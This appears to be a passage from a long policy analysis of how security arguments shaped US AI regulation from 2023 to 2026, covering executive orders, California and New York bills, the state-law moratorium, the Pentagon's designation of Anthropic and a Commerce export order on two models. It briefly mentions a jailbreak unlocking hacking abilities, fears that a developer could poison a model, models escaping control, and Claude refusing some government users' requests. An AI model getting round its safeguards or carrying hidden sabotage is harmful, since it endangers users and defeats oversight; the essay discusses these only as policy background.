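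The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code. Fletcher relied on programmers' ability to read source code. Nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way, so they are closer to object code, and she stressed that much software is not expressive. Researchers could reply that they publish weights so that others can test their work. If a court accepted this and followed *Junger*, the government would have to prove that a ban would reduce the harm, which would be difficult if people could download a similar model from China.

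## Security arguments in American fights over AI laws, 2023 to 2025

American officials began treating AI as a strategic asset well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, and in its final report in March 2021 the commission warned that the country was not prepared to compete in the AI era. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly to slow China's military use of AI. Neither step limited what American companies could build or release at home. Over the next three years, politicians in Washington and several states fought over whether to impose such limits, and people on both sides of most disputes cited security to support their position.

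### Biden's reporting order

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) on October 30, 2023. The order listed risks to national security alongside fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. On most of these subjects it only gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for developers, based on the Defense Production Act, was to report their largest training runs, how they protected the model weights, and their safety-test results.

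Until the Commerce Department chose final criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would need about 12 days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had yet used that much computation, so the order was aimed mostly at future models.

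Biden also used emergency powers. In a message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, he cited a continuing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks as the basis for new record-keeping on foreigners who rented American cloud computing, including to train large models. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, contrasted the order's broad social concerns, such as discrimination and job losses, with its use of a Cold War defense law. This criticism is only partly fair, because the reporting duty covered models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, and Biden did not use the defense law to regulate hiring software.

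Invoking national security gave President Biden a legal power over AI developers that he would otherwise have lacked, but it only let him demand information. Officials could not use the reporting duty to stop a release, even if a test result alarmed them, and the public had no right to see the reports. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump took office.

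Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In a statement that Abiri quotes, the Trump White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so Trump would very probably have revoked it even if nobody had mentioned China. He could end the duty it created with a signature because Biden had imposed it by executive order.

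### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a stricter law in California. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

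Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* frames the bill as protection against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

OpenAI accepted that these were security matters but drew the opposite conclusion, writing to Wiener on August 21 that "national security matters should be regulated at the federal level," where officials had the expertise to judge such weapons (OpenAI, 2024). It argued that states would compete with Washington for the few available specialists. It also said that clear federal rules would help the country keep its advantage over China, and that decisions about releasing models openly were tied to export controls. It would leave other subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, to the states.

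The point about expertise is reasonable, but the federal government had no binding safety standard to replace California's. OpenAI cited voluntary commitments, which it said had reinforced its existing practices. It also cited a bill supporting the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, which could not compel tests, and Biden's order, which Trump revoked five months later.

California's legislators passed the bill anyway, by 49–15 in the Assembly a week after the letter and then by 29–9 in the Senate. Companies that faced the same Chinese competitors disagreed about it. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

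Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, but rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act (Newsom 2024). He said he objected to the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could prove equally dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

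Governor Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not be his real ones. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill that the tech industry called* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign, and several of the state's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, took the rare step of asking for a veto. In his veto message, Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Concern for that industry is enough to explain the veto. If Newsom had privately found the security argument convincing, he would have had little reason to dismiss it, since it would have given him an easy excuse.

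### A memorandum, a proposed crash program and two new names

In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that pressed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to treat foreign spying on American developers as a priority. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for testing companies' models. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests of hacking and nuclear risks.

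Companies could still decline to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed two months earlier to let the institute test their models, so the memorandum mostly organized work that had already begun. The voluntary testing continued after the change of president, but the mandatory reports ended.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a much bolder proposal that November. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race China to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and give AI the highest priority in defense purchasing. Congress did not create the program. A year later Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission was an Energy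 Department effort to use AI in scientific research, and frontier models remained privately owned.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the CAISI in Rasser's proposal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the center testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

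Lutnick evidently saw security as a reason to regulate companies, while many critics at the time saw it as a reason not to. Neither institute could forbid a release before or after it was renamed, so the renaming affected which harms the testers looked for but did not change what developers were free to do.

### What companies told the White House

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump called for an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." When the White House asked for advice, companies used the president's language. In the submissions that Abiri quotes, Google repeated the goal word for word and welcomed it, and Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen America's "dominance." Amazon wrote that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

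Lobbyists routinely repeat officials' phrases, so the wording is weak evidence of what the companies believed. Comparing a company's requests before and after the political change is more informative. In August 2024 OpenAI praised Biden's order and asked for federal rules instead of California's. In March 2025 it asked for relief from state laws and offered in return a "voluntary partnership", under which the government would also share classified intelligence about threats. OpenAI preferred federal action to state laws both times, and it kept citing national security to justify that preference as the federal alternative became weaker.

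Anthropic also described energy supply as a security issue. It warned that a power shortage could push American developers overseas, and said authoritarian governments were already courting them. A company that needs electricity for its data centers has a commercial reason to ask for it, whether or not China is a threat.

The finished plan, published in July 2025, promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation," according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It also advised federal agencies not to direct AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws, while allowing for "prudent" ones. The submissions may have influenced such details, but they are very unlikely to have set the plan's direction, which Trump had announced before asking for advice.

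### The moratorium on state laws

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into the president's budget bill, which the House passed in May 2025. Supporters invoked the race with China and also complained about a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Senator Ted Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions generally have to concern federal money. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes how Cruz rewrote the proposed ban on state AI regulation over several weeks to comply with the Senate's rules. His version would have required states to hold off on regulating AI to receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

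Much of Cruz's own party opposed the moratorium. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the objectors, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the states had protected children and performers while Congress had failed to. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also wrote to lawmakers.

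Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on imitations of artists' voices. Blackburn backed out and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that even Cruz voted for removal. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

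The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and after it collapsed, senators had little reason to defend a provision that was sure to lose. Still, Cruz had needed to make concessions on children and country music because his own party was divided despite the argument about China.

Opponents of the moratorium generally did not deny that the United States was competing with China. Cantwell said that removing it would help the country write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI." Cruz named China among those who "hated the moratorium." In the terms of securitization theory, the Senate broadly accepted that there was a threat but rejected the measure proposed to address it.

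Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republican leaders were trying again, circulating new language that they hoped to put in the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year and treats it as security legislation, so it should have been a favorable place for an argument about China. State lawmakers, parents' groups, faith leaders and unions resisted, and House leaders dropped the provision before passage, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

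### The laws that followed in California and New York

With no federal ban on state AI laws, Wiener's second attempt succeeded when Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

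SB 53 defines catastrophes mainly in security terms. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The bill kept the hazard framing of the vetoed SB 1047 but dropped its proposed board and its requirements for outside audits and a shutdown capability.

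SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom's veto message had criticized SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models. This is odd if that criticism was his main reason for the veto. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do and lets them decide how safe a model should be. SB 53 also followed the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had appointed after the veto, which made the bill easier for him to accept.

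New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to California's law, though the New York law gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. She signed it in December, days after Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

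### Trump's order against state laws

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws. The order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. Trump told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" laws and deny the states that had them some of their remaining broadband money, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on grants.

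Trump's order contained little security policy apart from its opening. It did not invoke the Defense Production Act or an emergency. The task force would argue that state laws interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or were otherwise unlawful, arguments that could be made against a state law on any subject. It would consult the president's advisers on AI, science, economics and law, but the order gave no role to the national security adviser or the Defense Department.

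Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law to override conflicting state laws. The draft was to exempt state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and rules on how state governments use AI. The child-safety exemption addressed the complaint that had done most to defeat the moratorium. But the exemptions apply only to the draft law, so the task force may still challenge a child-safety law in court.

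Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order and that the attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026. The task force's first major case concerned a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The law was close to the kind of state regulation OpenAI had been willing to accept in 2024, and it had no obvious connection with a military contest.

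xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. Its legal claim was that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies take account of race and sex. One official added in the announcement that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security," but this was not part of the claim the department described.

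On April 27 the court suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI law at both sides' request. Colorado replaced the law on May 14, before any judge had ruled on whether it was constitutional. The new version mostly requires companies to tell people when they use the AI systems it covers. The privacy group EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

The administration therefore got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning the case. It is uncertain how much the lawsuit contributed to this. Industry had fought the law since 2024, and a group appointed by the governor had consulted on changes for about six months and proposed a narrower law in March, before xAI sued.

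Elsewhere the order has had less effect. Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules as of November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's, and EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, and Illinois joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models.

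### Which arguments changed the outcome?

Judged by whether the rule would probably have turned out differently without the security argument, the disputes fall into four groups.

| Effect of the security argument | Dispute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helped produce a limit | Biden's reporting duty | A defense law supplied the authority |
| Helped produce a limit | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Legislators aimed both at catastrophic harms such as weapons and cyberattacks |
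| Failed | The Manhattan-style program | Congress did not create it |
| Failed | The ban on state laws | Congress rejected it twice |
| Made no visible difference | Revocation of Biden's order | Trump's party had promised it on other grounds |
| Made no visible difference | The veto of SB 1047 | Newsom rejected the argument |
| Made no visible difference | The 2024 memorandum and the renamed institutes | Testing stayed voluntary |
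| Unsettled | Trump's order against state laws | No statute or court ruling, but Colorado weakened its law |

The successes all involve hazard framing, and they are modest. Developers had to report or disclose information, but no official gained the power to refuse a model. The state laws are also weaker examples than Biden's order, because a legislature can regulate a dangerous product without calling it a security threat.

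No civilian AI rule in these years clearly failed because of appeals to rivalry with China. Those appeals worked best with a president who already opposed the rules and worst in the Senate, where governors and parents also had influence. Counting only votes and vetoes may understate the appeals' effect, because legislators may also have weakened bills in advance or never introduced them. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and fear of losing ground to China could be one reason. But developers had also objected to SB 1047's cost and the risk of lawsuits, so a researcher would need the drafts and private correspondence to tell which objection led Wiener to propose a weaker bill.

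## Security powers used against Anthropic in 2026

While legislators argued over new rules for AI, the executive branch twice used existing security laws against Anthropic. The Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Just over three months later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreigner used its two newest models, and the company shut them down for everyone. Neither action rested on a law about the safety of AI models, so both disputes were about how broadly officials could apply laws written for saboteurs and exporters.

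### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

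In fall 2025 officials asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons when a mistake could be so grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

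Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but demanded that it accept the new term by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and too valuable to give up.

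Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Officials wrote the supporting paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

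Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording. Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through the global technology trade. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California on March 9.

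### Could the military rely on Claude?

Michael warned in his memo that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party," and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He objected that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that company leaders had stated at a December meeting that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

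The government's best defense is that a commander cannot inspect everything Claude's training did, and so cannot be sure that Claude will carry out a lawful order that conflicts with its written principles. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow these principles and to refuse certain tasks, and that such restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once.

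Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can replace the politicians who direct the armed forces but not a supplier's executives, and Congress has the power to ban autonomous weapons.

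Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Once Claude is running on military systems, the company cannot see users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it. The two limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the military operation.

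In California, the government did not contest the technical evidence. It stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version of the model. Any developer could do this in principle, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. So its reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

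Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about the label and how far the ban extended. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

### Two courts, two answers

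Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, and it upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25.

| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An adversary's | Any person's |
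| Was there a supply-chain risk? | No: officials had no specific reason to expect sabotage | Yes: officials had "ample support" |
| Why did officials act? | Mainly because Anthropic criticized them in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When did Anthropic have to get a hearing? | Before the designation | Soon afterwards was enough |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. A company that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks is easier to describe as "any person" who may "manipulate" a product than as an adversary planning sabotage. The Defense Department stressed this difference in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the last two rows of the table concern Anthropic's constitutional rights, which do not depend on which law Hegseth used, and the judges reached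 opposite conclusions about those rights from much the same events.

### How far the judges deferred

Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she checked whether officials had acted as if they believed their own warning. She thought nobody would treat a suspected saboteur the way they had treated Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had pursued a deal the day after the designation. By April the White House was discussing possible collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos.

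She also found that officials had bypassed safeguards on the power. The department's rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical notices that discussed none. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing private business with Anthropic.

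At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin thought this showed how much the government could do to its critics if courts accepted a loss of trust as a sufficient security reason.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to officials. MeriTalk reported that in April its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. In September Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They mainly described a danger that Claude might not perform as the military needed, which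 is easier to establish than a plan by Anthropic to sabotage it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Judges often defer to officials on security because officials have secret information they cannot share. That reason was weak here because the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket in California, so the D.C. Circuit was deferring to Hegseth's judgment about public facts.

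Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* connects the case to two Supreme Court decisions. In 2018 the Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, largely accepting the stated security purpose. But a year later it rejected the administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it considered the reason contrived. If deference depends on expertise, an intelligence official's assessment would deserve a good deal of it, and much more than a memo that a contract negotiator wrote after his superior had announced the result.

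### Where the designation stands

Lin's ruling left in place Anthropic's designation under the 2018 act. A week later, Michael wrote that the company "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The government was likely to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

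On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motives. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The act lets officials delay notice only for an urgent national security interest, and the months of polite negotiation and six-month period for phasing Claude out suggest the matter was not urgent.

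The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the request by November 20, so the designation remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. But full courts rehear very few cases, so three examples are weak evidence.

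### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei on June 12, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order even covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

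The reported trigger was a jailbreak that might have given users access to hacking abilities the models' safeguards were supposed to block. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). He did not explain how they would do so, and Anthropic said he had given no specific national security reason.

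Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, before midnight. Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, but the company had no other quick way to obey him.

### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

Lutnick's order combined two features of export law. The first was the "is informed" letter, the tool officials had used on Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. It works as follows:

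1. Officials decide that certain exports could help a dangerous user, such as a foreign military intelligence service.
2. They write to a particular company, usually in private, and name the products and recipients that worry them.
3. The company immediately needs a license for those exports, with no public consultation.
4. The company may apply for licenses, but the requirement lasts until officials withdraw it.

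Each letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with an equally capable model can carry on as before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, as unprecedented.

The second feature was the deemed export, which takes place inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a file containing a controlled model's weights, the law treats the company as having exported the weights to Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

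### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Most customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive its weights. Export law clearly covers the Canadian engineer if the weights are controlled technology, but it much less clearly covers a Canadian customer in the same city who only types a question.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling such an exchange a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch." The essay relies largely on the Commerce Department's rules. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Its definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code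 from it.

The department could reply that a model's answers reveal more about its abilities than they seem to. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic itself had warned that Chinese laboratories were copying its models' abilities this way. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which the rules do not treat as a release. The comparison holds only if distillation is similarly slow and imperfect. If foreign developers can cheaply reproduce much of a model's ability from its answers, then access to the model gives them something valuable, though the existing rules may still not cover it.

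Rozenshtein's theory that dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology would avoid the question of whether the model has been released, because a user receives the answer. But Lutnick required licenses for whole models and did not identify any forbidden answers.

The other legal grounds were no stronger. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to foreigners from every country. He also cited a section of the 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description well, but that does not settle whether using the model counts as exporting it. The government might have relied on its published list of controlled items instead, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have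 added model weights to the list.

### How the order ended

Anthropic complied and met with officials about security. On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, without describing them.

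Fable 5 returned on June 30, 18 days after the shutdown. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so export licensing no longer limited who could use either model. He said the bureau that administers the controls had evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, but he did not publish a test that other developers could use to check their own models.

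While the order was in force, Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. In its June 23 complaint, the company disputed that access to a hosted model is a release and argued that the models and their answers fall under the exemption for "informational materials" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The second argument has a weakness, because Lutnick had used a different law. The export rules have a similar exception for widely distributed software, but a court would have to decide whether it covers a model that customers can use but not download.

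The withdrawal came a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so a court no longer had an order to stop. Daniel Bernstein's 1990s challenge to the encryption rules took about four years to reach an appeals court decision, but those rules stayed in place while he fought them. An emergency order that lasts 18 days can do considerable harm to a business and end before a judge has read the arguments.

Congress had little more success. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), written six days after the order, asked Lutnick about what appeared to be a significant new use of export powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision in advance and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

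### A case for stopping first

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives the best defense of the June order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access immediately and argue about the technical evidence later. Waiting for complete evidence could have given attackers time to use the flaw, whereas the government could quickly reverse a mistaken suspension, and it reversed this one within weeks.

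The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the order on the practical ground that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. This is a good argument about weights that anyone can download, but it doesn't fit a hosted model, which runs on servers its developer controls. Anthropic switched off both models within hours, so enforcement was unusually easy.

A better objection is that nationality was the wrong test. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Export law gave Lutnick no direct power over Americans' access, so his order addressed this danger only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that checked passports could have kept the flawed model available to every American.

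### Penalizing limits and imposing them

| | Pentagon designation | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Defense secretary, with court review afterwards | Commerce secretary, without review by other agencies |
| Stringency | No limit on building or releasing models, but a heavy penalty for a developer's own limits | Very high for 18 days, then none |
| Reviewability | Moderate: a public record and two reasoned rulings, but strong deference in one | Low: a private letter, little explanation and an unexplained agreement |

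In both cases, officials acted under powers Congress had given them, but Congress had little influence over how they used those powers. The Commerce Department is formally a civilian agency, yet Lutnick acted faster and explained less than Hegseth, who had to defend his decision in court.

The designation weakened private restraint without repealing any public rule. Trade groups told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the designation would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Other developers now have to consider that if they limit military use, they might lose other customers as well as the military contract. Supporters of the designation may welcome this, since they think elected officials should set such limits, but punishing a company for its limits does not lead Congress to write better ones.

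In March, officials treated Claude's ability to refuse their requests as a security risk, and in June they acted because users could reportedly get around its refusals. Both positions make sense for a government that wants to use AI freely and keep it away from rivals, but they make less sense as a policy on the technology's dangers, because developers can't tell from either one how safe a model has to be before release.

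Anthropic asked for such a standard during the shutdown. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Rasser's proposed review agency is one version of this idea. Trump's June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing for AI models, but Anthropic still faced a licensing requirement for 18 days.

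A harsher order may also be harder to challenge in practice. Lin's injunction in March limited the damage from the designation, so Anthropic could spend months in court. The June order cut off all sales of two new models at once, so every day of litigation would have been expensive. Negotiating was sensible for the company, but as a result the public learned very little about what the government had demanded or what Anthropic had agreed to.

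## Congress and the voluntary review of AI models in 2026

During the June shutdown, Anthropic asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. Members of Congress proposed several such processes over the following months, but Congress passed none of them. Meanwhile, the Trump administration built a review process from an executive order, an unpublished framework and voluntary promises. Framing AI as a security issue may have moved these decisions away from Congress, or Congress may simply have failed to act, as it had for years.

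### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

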